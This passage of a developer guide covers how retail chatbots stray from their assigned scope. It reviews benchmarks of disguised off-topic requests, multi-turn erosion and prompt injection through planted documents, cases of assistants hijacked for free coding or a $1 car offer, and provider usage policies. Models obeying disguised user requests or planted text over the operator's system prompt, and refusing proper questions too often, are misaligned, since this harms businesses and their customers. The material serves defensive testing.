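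The language of the question also matters. Mistral 24B, which had the best English score in the main comparison, accepted 73% of proper questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. A shop that tested only in English wouldn't learn that the model was refusing about half of the proper questions from its Hindi-speaking customers.

The benchmark's in-scope questions were also easy to classify, because Lei and colleagues replaced any that an annotator judged out of scope. They would probably have replaced a request like the one for a courgette recipe, so real customers may be refused more often than these figures suggest.

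### Results for commercial models

Lei and colleagues also tested six models that developers can only rent, in English. The table gives percentages, except for the score.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
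| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |

The expensive models did much better than the cheap ones, which is inconvenient for shops that would normally use cheap models to answer routine questions in bulk. Even the expensive models weren't secure, and Lei and colleagues give examples in which further rewording got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned role.

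These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their providers have since released several newer generations. Gong and colleagues found low success rates for injections with an unrelated goal, but those injections were in documents. An off-topic request typed by a customer may succeed more often, because models learn to give a user more authority than a document.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that look for security holes keep to the systems they have permission to examine. Each agent attempts a task without any limits and then, in a separate trial, with a stated scope. The unrestricted trial shows whether the agent is capable of the task, so that inability isn't mistaken for obedience. A second model then reads the full record of the agent's actions, because an agent can cross the boundary and still fail at the task, in which case the final result wouldn't show the violation.

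### One failure makes the next more likely

Most of these tests use a fresh conversation for each question, but a customer who gets one off-topic answer can ask for another. Lei and colleagues tested this with the human resources assistant, using five open-weight models. They began each conversation with a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked another off-topic question.

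On Llama-3.3 70B, the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, and for disguised ones from 68.9% to 2.8%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. This assistant started out far stricter than the average across all 21 assistants, so a strict prompt doesn't prevent this drop.

One likely reason is that the earlier answer stays in the text the model receives and serves as an example of how to respond. A developer can test this by removing the off-topic exchange from the conversation before the next message and checking whether the model starts refusing off-topic requests again.

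### Two reminders that cost almost nothing

Lei and colleagues suspect that the user's message, which comes just before the reply, weakens the effect of the system prompt. They tried two remedies that each add a short instruction after that message. One, P-ground, directs the model back to the system prompt. The other, Q-ground, has the model reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which should remove any disguise.

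The table shows the effect in English. The last column gives the percentage of proper questions the assistant accepted before and after the P-ground reminder.

| Model | Original score | With Q-ground | With P-ground | Proper questions accepted with P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 99.6 → 98.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 84.6 → 86.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 95.1 → 84.4 |
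| Mistral 24B | 80.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 73.1 → 79.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 73.7 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 96.7 → 56.6 |

The improvement for Llama-3.3 is remarkable for one added sentence, as its refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the same reminder made the assistant refuse 43% of proper questions, and on Gemma-3 it made it refuse 63%. Mistral 24B improved in English, yet in Hindi the share of proper questions it accepted fell from 67% to 19%. (The paper's text swaps the two remedies' results for the commercial models, but the individual rates agree with the table here.)

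Q-ground is the safer reminder to try first. It raised the English score of every model except Gemma-3, and its largest drawback was a drop of about 15 points in Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper questions. The retailer would still have to test either reminder on its own model and in every language its customers use.

Lei and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's internal calculations as it generated a reply, which raised scores by 3 to 17 points in a small trial with two assistants. The method requires direct access to the model, which a retailer that rents one doesn't have.

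### What off-topic answers cost the developer

Most off-topic answers harm only the developer, and often only slightly. In March 2026, a LinkedIn post showed the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant answering coding questions. Amazon's Rufus was also doing unrelated work for users that month. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) called the Chipotle incident at most "a minor embarrassment", since most people only made jokes. It described the problem as serious only when an assistant's answers involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Chipotle soon stopped its assistant from having irrelevant conversations.

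Developers then connected Chipotle's assistant to a coding program so that other people could use it as a free coding model, and one developer invited others to do the same with the assistants of other large companies. Chipotle changed its system to prevent this. In Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the privacy lawyer Joseph DeMarco compared the practice to taking too many free cheese samples in a supermarket, and the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz said that it didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, though neither of them works for Chipotle.

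Vercel, a web hosting company, describes a more expensive case from its own records. On 12 April 2026, traffic to its technical documentation assistant rose to about ten times its normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate, the model would have cost more than $10,000 a day. The requests came from so many internet addresses that limiting each address had little effect. Vercel sells the product it used to block them, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its figures are plausible. At 1,300 requests a minute, or about 1.9 million a day, $10,000 works out at roughly half a cent per request.

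*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to 64 AI services into general-purpose AI access, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. Shop assistants are a small part of this. Just over half of the projects used at least one of four general chat services, from DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. The study counts projects, not the amount of text they generate, so it can't show how much money the services lost. A garden shop is an unlikely target while free chat services remain easier to exploit, but Chipotle's experience shows that a well-known brand can attract people who misuse its assistant partly as a joke.

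An assistant can also make offers that its owner doesn't want. In December 2023, a user got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a car for $1. The dealer didn't honour the offer, but that doesn't settle whether a company is legally bound by its assistant's promises. Other users got the chatbot to write Python code and, apparently, to recommend a Ford.

In The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, the chatbot's supplier, Fullpath, said that the chatbot had thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts that weekend and never shared dealership data. The published conversations include off-topic replies, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to attempts to get data. Still, only screenshots of the successes spread online. When The Autopian's reporter tried the chatbot that Sunday, it only offered help with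 buying a car. The failure rate can't be calculated from the screenshots or Fullpath's statement, because nobody published how many off-topic requests worked.

Giving regulated advice may be the most serious breach of scope. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to use a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, answering could breach regulations or professional rules even if the answer is medically correct and would pass an accuracy test.

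The garden retailer sells products that can hurt people, so it can't have its assistant refuse every medical question. A customer who has splashed weedkiller in his eye needs the first-aid instructions from the label and the number of an emergency service. The scope should require the assistant to provide both without adding treatment advice of its own.

### How a few long sessions can dominate the bill

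Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The count includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. If each of the garden assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations uses 3,000 tokens, the total is:

100,000 × 3,000 = 300 million tokens

Suppose that people also use the assistant for 2,000 coding sessions. These use far more text, because a coding program sends the model large files and repeats much of the conversation with each request. At 500,000 tokens a session, they add:

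2,000 × 500,000 = 1,000 million tokens, or one billion

Conversations have risen by 2%, but token use has more than quadrupled. At an assumed price of £2 per million tokens, the monthly bill rises from £600 to £2,600.

By comparison, 2,000 courgette recipes or school essays of ordinary length would use 6 million tokens and cost £12. Nearly all of the expense comes from the length of the sessions rather than their topic. The retailer can therefore limit the cost without detecting off-topic requests. If it ended every conversation at 20,000 tokens, the 2,000 coding sessions would cost £80 instead of £2,000, and few customers asking about roses would reach the limit.

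People could get round that limit by starting new conversations. A daily spending cap would bound the loss, but once freeloaders had used up the budget, genuine customers couldn't use the assistant. An alert at, say, twice the normal hourly use would give the retailer time to act before that happened.

### Does a harmless answer show that control has failed?

On these figures, an off-topic answer of ordinary length isn't worth much effort to prevent. Lei and colleagues, however, argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control", and that the same weakness could lead to costly failures, such as a false promise to a customer.

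Their follow-up experiment gives this some support, because one disguised question made the assistant refuse later questions much less often. But the later questions were also harmless exam questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant became more likely to promise a refund or reveal private data.

Other results suggest that the two kinds of failure are at least partly separate. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 49 of the 50 GPT Store applications did tasks from many categories, yet none carried out a plainly worded malicious request. On Coze, fewer applications did such a wide range of tasks, but 13 carried out a malicious request. The platforms use different models, which limits the comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of plain off-topic questions but refused 78% of disguised ones, which is also hard to explain if answering trivia means that the system prompt no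 longer has any effect.

The effort needed to get an out-of-scope answer is a better guide than the answer itself to whether the failure is worth investigating. If a customer asks for a courgette recipe and gets one, the assistant may simply have had no instruction about recipes. The retailer can add one or decide to allow them. If the prompt clearly forbids writing code, but a user gets some by disguising the request as a question about a watering schedule, the user has overridden an instruction, and the failure is worth investigating, like the prankster's insult.

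### A scope test for the garden retailer

The retailer starts with a written list of what the assistant should answer, refuse or pass on, including the borderline cases. It then tests each group separately.

| Group | What the testers send | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | Real questions from the logs, in customers' own wording | 300 | An answer |
| Borderline | Recipes, pests in a neighbour's tree, repairs to another shop's mower | 100 | Whatever the written list says |
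| Plain off-topic | Essays, code, political opinions | 200 | A short refusal |
| Disguised off-topic | The same tasks, reworded to look like garden business | 200 | A short refusal |
| Regulated | Medical, legal and financial questions | 100 | A referral, with first-aid instructions from the label where they apply |
| After a failure | Off-topic requests in conversations that already contain an off-topic answer | 100 | A short refusal |

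The on-topic questions should include some with short or non-standard wording, because Rufus handled product questions badly when they left out the word "is". Testers should also run the off-topic tasks once without the retailer's restrictions, as *ScopeBench* does, to see how many refusals are due to the prompt and how many occur anyway.

Graders need to read the whole reply, since an assistant can say that it only handles garden questions and then write an off-topic essay anyway. They should also check its actions, because it might look up a customer's order when it shouldn't, then refuse the off-topic request in a reply that looks fine.

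Finally, the testers should take any disguise that worked on a harmless task and try it on requests that matter, such as a voucher, a late return or another customer's address. This shows whether the argument about lost control holds for the retailer's own assistant. If the wording that produced a Python script also produces a voucher, the retailer should have ordinary software check every voucher against the shop's rules, because rewriting the prompt would only block the disguises that the testers found.

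## Checking outputs against the model provider's terms

The retailer can change its scope list at any time, but it has to accept its provider's usage policy as written. Generating a school essay does the retailer almost no harm, but generating two hundred campaign posts could lead some providers to cut off its access to the model.

### The policies in force in late 2026

Two of the three largest providers revised their rules in the autumn of 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and dates from December 2024.

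All three prohibit child sexual exploitation, violent extremism, the promotion of self-harm, intimate images of people who haven't consented, harassment, fraud, spam, malware, and monitoring people without their permission. They also prohibit attempts to bypass the provider's safeguards and require human involvement when software makes decisions that seriously affect someone's job, housing, health or finances.

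The providers' policies differ on toxic output. Google's list includes hate speech and "the insulting of others". Anthropic's covers hateful behaviour and discrimination. OpenAI's includes harassment, defamation and hate-based violence, but not hate speech as such. A racist joke from the garden assistant is therefore a clearer breach of Google's policy than of OpenAI's. The false claim that a rival nursery sells diseased plants could breach OpenAI's rule on defamation.

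The largest differences concern three other topics.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Forbids campaign messages at scale, even honest ones | Forbids deception, such as fake supporters or false voting information | Forbids misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
| Sexual content involving adults | Forbids sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Forbids all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat | Forbids explicit content, such as pornography |
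| Professional advice | Forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Allows it if a qualified person reviews it first and the recipient knows AI was involved | Forbids misleading claims of expertise, if meant to deceive |

A publisher that wants a tool for writing explicit romance novels can't build it on Claude. It could ask Google about an exception for artistic work. OpenAI's policy has no general ban on explicit scenes between adults, but its model may still refuse to write them, because the policy only limits how customers may use the model.

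The rules on advice in Anthropic's policy exempt general information from human review, so the garden retailer's assistant can repeat the label's first-aid instructions to the customer with weedkiller in his eye. If he writes that his eye still burns after ten minutes and asks whether he needs a doctor, an answer based on his symptoms is medical triage. A qualified person would have to review that answer first, and nobody at a garden shop can do that in time.

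OpenAI's rule on tailored advice that requires a licence now addresses developers more directly. In October 2025, its *Usage policies* prohibited providing such advice. The current text prohibits building or offering tools that provide it. The law firm Baker Donelson had already pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the 2025 rules applied to business accounts and to services built on OpenAI's models.

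### Rules that depend on context or permission

Some rules can't be checked from the reply alone. Anthropic, for example, lets a model approve an insurance claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person has to review a refusal or a reduced payment. It prohibits impersonation but accepts clearly disclosed parody. It also requires every chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface, so the garden assistant could break the policy even if all its replies were acceptable.

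Other rules depend on the provider's permission. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, and must approve national security and law enforcement work. Anthropic has programmes through which security and life-science customers can apply for looser safeguards, and may agree different terms with governments. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large, but its policy gives no procedure for requesting one.

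Testing may also need the provider's permission. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection without prior authorisation, OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Google prohibits manipulating a model into breaking its policies. Read literally, these clauses could cover some of the retailer's toxicity tests, especially those that try to provoke hate speech. Tests of the retailer's own scope are less of a problem because they target limits set by the retailer, not the provider. The retailer should describe the riskier tests to its provider in writing before running them, and keep the reply.

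### How a customer can put the retailer's account at risk

Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. But a customer asking about hedge trimmers has probably never seen it and may not know the assistant runs on Claude. The retailer has an account, so Anthropic can take action against it more easily than against the customer.

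The retailer therefore needs its own terms that prohibit customers from doing what the provider prohibits and allow it to block those who try. These terms don't protect the retailer's account with the provider, however. If a customer uses an injection to make the assistant write phishing emails, the request reaches the provider under the retailer's credentials. In an indirect injection, the customer has done nothing wrong, and the person who planted the text has no relationship with either company.

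Some licences for downloadable models state this responsibility explicitly. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of health models, prohibits developers from using the models for illegal or malicious activities and from allowing others to do so. A developer that leaves such a model open to abuse could therefore breach the policy through its users' actions. The policy is harder to enforce when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because Google can't see the conversations or switch the model off and would have to rely on the licence.

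A supplier that plants a preference for its own fertiliser may also be breaking a provider's rules. Since November, Anthropic has explicitly prohibited using its products to feed search engines and AI systems content that misrepresents its origin or independence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, describes this as one of the main changes for marketers, along with the ban on fake reviews. The clause covers fake customer reviews that a supplier writes with Claude, but not ones it writes by hand.

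### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

A breach doesn't normally lead straight to a ban. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out four possible steps for developers who use its Gemini models:

1. Google emails the developer to understand the use and bring it into line.
2. It limits the developer's use of the model for a time.
3. It suspends access for a time.
4. For serious violations, and as a last resort, it closes the account permanently.

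The last step can also remove access to other Google services, so a retailer that relies on Google for email and advertising could lose those along with its chatbot. Google includes an appeal link when it contacts a developer about a suspension or closure, and OpenAI also accepts appeals.

Anthropic can warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Rijo compared the old and new policy wording and found that Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, a lower threshold than in the 2025 policy, which let it act if it learned of one. Anthropic also says that a blocked output isn't by itself a sign of a violation, which should reassure a retailer whose customers occasionally type something offensive.

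Some providers let developers attach a user identifier to each request, a code that stands for one customer without revealing their name. If one person sends most of the abusive requests, the provider can tell the retailer which code to block. Without identifiers, the provider sees 100,000 conversations a month from a single account and can only act against the whole account. Identifiers work less well for an assistant that doesn't require customers to log in, because a person can get a new code by opening a new browser session.

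Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. The figures for early 2025 are in Anthropic (2025), those for late 2025 are in Anthropic (2026), and the latest are in its July update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
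| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The totals cover all kinds of accounts and several sets of rules, including Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves, so they don't show how many developers lost access or how often a user's request was the cause. The success rate of appeals also doesn't show how often bans were mistaken, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal in early 2026, and people who opened accounts to send spam have little reason to appeal. Still, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which makes a mistaken ban a risk worth planning for.

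*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, a post on a developers' blog, describes recent reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but preparing for it takes little work. The retailer can keep a second provider's model tested and ready, or at least prepare a contact form to replace the assistant during an appeal.

### What the provider has to lose

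Providers enforce these rules partly to protect themselves. The clearest recent case of legal exposure is xAI's. In the winter of 2025–26, users had its model Grok turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20,000 such images in about two weeks. The European Commission called the images illegal, and the British regulator Ofcom began to investigate. Grok was xAI's own product, so xAI couldn't point to a separate developer. When a model is part of someone else's product, at least one other party stands between the provider and the user.

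That distance also partly protects the provider's reputation, because a screenshot of an insult shows the retailer's logo, and Anthropic doesn't require developers to disclose which model they use. Serious misuse can still make the provider's name public. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) acknowledges that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

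Monitoring is expensive. Google keeps the prompts, context and outputs of Gemini developers for 55 days, scans them automatically, and may have staff review projects that repeatedly look suspicious. If a provider served 10,000 shops the size of the garden retailer and its scanner flagged one conversation in a thousand, it would flag a million conversations a month. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 33,000 hours a month, or roughly 200 full-time staff. No provider could afford to have staff read them all, which helps explain why automated systems do most of the monitoring and sometimes make mistakes.

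The provider also can't see how outputs are used. It can read the system prompt and the messages, but it can't tell whether a nurse checked the advice before a patient received it, or whether a user published two hundred posts under one name or two hundred different names. OpenAI used to know more about its customers' products. According to its changelog, it required developers to register their applications until November 2022, and to wait for approval until October 2022. It then switched to monitoring traffic, which can cover far more customers but reveals less about each one.

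### A comparison of five providers' terms

Davidson and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these policies. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, matched the other companies' clauses against them, and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. Then they recorded which providers addressed each of 15 broad categories.

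Anthropic's terms addressed all 15 categories, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Only four categories appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Davidson and colleagues found no specific clause on non-consensual intimate images of adults in the terms of xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, but Anthropic's current policy has one.

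The counts are a poor measure of strictness because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings. Davidson and colleagues also left Google's entry for privacy blank, although Google's policy, unchanged since 2024, prohibits violating people's privacy and tracking them without consent. A table like this may omit a topic that a short policy covers in half a sentence.

Their more useful finding for a developer is that the rules are spread across several documents. Google has a prohibited use policy, separate terms for its Gemini interface, and wider terms for all its developer services. The wider terms restrict professional advice given without a professional's involvement, but the shorter prohibited use policy does not, so a retailer that read only the policy would miss the restriction.

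Terms are also a poor guide to how applications behave. Zhang and colleagues tested published applications, and most completed a malicious task after some rewording, regardless of the platform's policy.

### Are the terms too vague or too broad?

Davidson and colleagues describe the terms as often highly specific yet vague, so users have to guess what a company meant. They give the example of emotion research, which many social scientists do, although Anthropic prohibits systems that infer a person's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

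The garden retailer could have the same problem. If it uses a model to find angry messages and answer them first, it is inferring emotions, which Anthropic's clause appears to prohibit. The same section exempts content moderation and analysis that people have agreed to, but it is unclear whether sorting complaints counts as either. OpenAI's rule on emotions covers only workplaces and education, so it would probably allow this feature. Google's ban on insulting others, taken literally, would rule out a rude birthday poem for a friend.

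Davidson and colleagues also see a conflict between the cautious terms and the companies' marketing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026. That criticism is weaker for Anthropic, because its policy allows medical uses with human review, which a hospital can provide.

Providers write broad rules because they can't foresee every misuse, and because a precise rule shows abusers exactly how far they can go. Anthropic says it added its new section on deceptive campaigns in response to misuse it had seen, and that the section mostly gathers rules from four others. OpenAI says it limits campaigning to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason doesn't depend on any single message being harmful, so the ban covers honest messages too.

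Anthropic's policy changes support the critics on politics. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting any candidate, party or issue. In 2025, the company replaced its blanket bans on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. In November 2026, it also dropped its ban on personalised campaign targeting. These two relaxations suggest that Anthropic found its earlier rules too broad.

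Clearer wording also has a drawback for developers. Anthropic describes most of its latest policy changes as clarifications, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns product teams that a client or their own lawyers can now hold them to whatever the policy states explicitly.

### Turning a clause into a testable rule

Before a tester can check an assistant's outputs against a clause such as "no political campaigning", someone has to decide what the clause means for that product. The procedure below produces a rule that two graders should apply the same way.

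1. **Copy the clause with its date**, together with any definition or examples the provider has published elsewhere.
2. **Split it into conditions.** These usually concern the subject, the act, the scale, the intent and any exceptions.
3. **Mark what the application can observe.** The subject is normally visible in the text. Scale may be visible only across several conversations, and intent often isn't visible at all.
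4. **Write the rule using only observable conditions.** Where a condition is invisible, choose the stricter reading if a refusal would cost customers little, and otherwise send the case to a person.
5. **Write examples of allowed, forbidden and borderline requests**, and have two people label them separately. If they disagree often, rewrite the rule.
6. **Turn each example into several test messages**: a plain one, a disguised one, and one in which the request arrives through a planted document.
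7. **Repeat the test when the provider changes its policy or the retailer changes its model.**

The sixth step can follow the approach in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) defined 13 hazard categories and used templates to generate 43,090 test prompts for seven of them. The templates combined sentence fragments with different kinds of request. They also distinguished typical, malicious and vulnerable users, which is useful for a shop because a question about weedkiller that is routine from most customers could be a warning sign from one who has mentioned wanting to die.

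### Campaign material from the garden assistant

In an earlier example, a user got the garden assistant to write two hundred posts backing a council candidate. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing campaign messages at scale that argue, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to every user, not only official campaigns, and they prohibit mass-producing individually tailored messages even if a person checks them before they are sent. OpenAI does allow users to get help with a speech that a person will deliver, or with ideas for slogans.

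The table applies the three policies to requests that a customer might make.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stakes will hold an election placard in clay soil? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit a speech I'm giving in support of the candidate | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write one post backing the candidate for my own page | Borderline | Allowed | Allowed |
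| Write a letter asking the council to save our allotments | Borderline | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write 200 truthful posts for the campaign's own account | Forbidden | Allowed if nothing about their origin misleads | Allowed if nothing about their origin misleads |
| Write 200 posts to publish under invented names | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tell the other side's supporters the wrong polling date | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

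The single post is borderline because OpenAI's definition of campaigning requires scale, but its list of prohibited examples includes posts without saying how many. The letter isn't campaigning under that definition, since it concerns no candidate, party or ballot measure. It could still count as lobbying, which OpenAI prohibits but doesn't define on the same page.

The retailer can avoid resolving either case by having its assistant refuse to write or edit any text that supports or opposes a candidate, party, ballot measure or council decision. It loses almost nothing by doing this, because the assistant is there to sell plants and tools. This rule leaves out the conditions about scale and intent, which the assistant can't observe reliably. The placard question has to stay in the test as an allowed example, because a crude filter for election words would block it and lose the sale.

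The provider's rule still helps determine how serious a failure is. Editing the speech only takes the assistant outside its scope, but writing the posts under invented names breaches every policy in the table. After such a breach, the retailer should find out how it happened, block the user and keep a record in case the provider asks.

Such requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week, or about five, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate the garden assistant would receive two a month, though a shop's assistant probably receives fewer than a general chatbot. OpenAI's broader rule would also count honest campaign messages, which Anthropic's figure leaves out.

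A user who wants two hundred posts can ask for five at a time in forty conversations. A grader who reads one of them sees a small lapse in scope, and the campaign is visible only in a count across conversations. The retailer could flag any customer whose messages trigger the political rule more than three times in a week, if the assistant can recognise returning customers.

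## Choosing filters and setting their thresholds

A rule that flags a customer after three political messages depends on software to recognise those messages, and the software will sometimes be wrong. The retailer should first consider simpler changes, because some of them prevent unwanted output without recognising it.

### Six places to intervene

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
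| Narrower system prompt | Off-topic requests made in good faith, political opinions | Disguised requests, planted text, bias from training |
| Fewer documents to read | Planted slurs, hidden brand preferences, altered facts | Anything the customer types, bias from training |
| Input check | Abuse, plain off-topic requests, familiar injections | Planted text it doesn't read, bad replies to innocent questions |
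| Output check | Slurs and forbidden subjects, whatever caused them | Slants that look like ordinary advice, actions already taken |
| Limits on length and rate | Free coding sessions, mass-produced posts, repeated attacks | Any single bad reply |
| Fixed answers | Invented refund promises, wrong deadlines, improvised medical advice | Everything in the rest of the chat |

Limiting what the assistant reads is the best protection against a planted preference, which filters can rarely detect. The garden retailer could give the assistant each product's price, size, ingredients and average star rating, and leave out the reviews and the supplier's description. A star rating can't contain an instruction, but without the reviews the assistant can no longer tell a customer that reviewers find a mower noisy.

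Fixed answers work best where the exact wording matters. When a customer asks about returns, ordinary software can send the policy text, so the model can't misstate a 30-day return window as 90 days.

A check on the user's input runs before the model, so blocking a request at that stage saves the cost of a reply. But this check misses text planted in a fetched page, which only a check on the page or the reply could catch.

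### How models learn to rank instructions

A narrower system prompt helps only if the model prioritizes it over instructions from users and documents. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train this. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user messages in a training set so that part of each conflicted with the system prompt. They then rewarded the model being trained for following the system prompt, rejecting the conflicting part, and helping with the rest. If a customer asked the garden assistant for pruning dates and a political limerick, the ideal reply would give only the dates.

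According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current methods rank instructions by the type of message they appear in, with fewer than five levels, and treat all instructions in the same type of message as equal. The retailer's returns policy and a supplier's product page therefore have the same rank if the assistant fetches both as documents. Rules that must take priority belong in the system prompt.

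*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that even after such training, models can give too much weight to the user's request. Models that grade other models have a similar fault. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they often preferred replies that obeyed the user but broke the system prompt, and most did worse than random guessing on a group of examples with many such conflicts. A retailer that uses a model to grade its scope tests should check a sample of the grades by hand.

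### How well the ranking holds

The broadest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It ran 2,688 scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. In others, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a product page, contained instructions meant to change how the model did the user's task. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranked instruction, as a percentage.

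| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok followed the system prompt almost as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 but followed planted text far more often, so a retailer has to test both kinds of conflict.

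Limits on topics and opinions held best, at 93.8% on average. Lei and colleagues found much worse results, but their test was harder because they disguised off-topic questions as part of the assistant's job. Instructions not to use any tools held only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. If the garden assistant shouldn't issue vouchers, the retailer should disconnect the voucher tool instead of telling the model not to use it.

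In tests with planted text, the models refused to close other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time but avoided misreporting a tool's information only 45.4% of the time. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that small false changes are harder to resist than obvious attacks. Each scenario had only one user message, and nobody adapted the attacks to a particular model, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

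Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. These drops may come from replies that kept the original rule but changed the script, since those also failed. A retailer that wants an exact refusal should have ordinary software send it.

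Warnings about text from tools had less predictable effects. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted planted text about 31% of the time. With a detailed warning, Grok resisted it 88.9% of the time and Nova 35.2%.

Models also have trouble applying a business's own rules. *GuideBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, all now old, on 1,272 tasks with written rules that sometimes contradicted common sense. GPT-4o got 86.5% right with the rules and 80.9% without them, so it could do most of the tasks by common sense alone. On the mathematical tasks, the best model scored only 65.4%, so a retailer should have software, not the model, calculate refunds, even if the prompt explains the formula clearly.

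### Forbidden topics or permitted tasks

A developer can define scope by listing what the assistant must refuse or by listing what it may do. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. A separate model read each user message or reply and decided whether to block it. Uber, where the study was done, uses this kind of filter on its own assistants. The test set had 2,180 messages for four fictional assistants, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. The table gives percentages.

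| What the filter was given | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6 | 57.3 | 85.7 |
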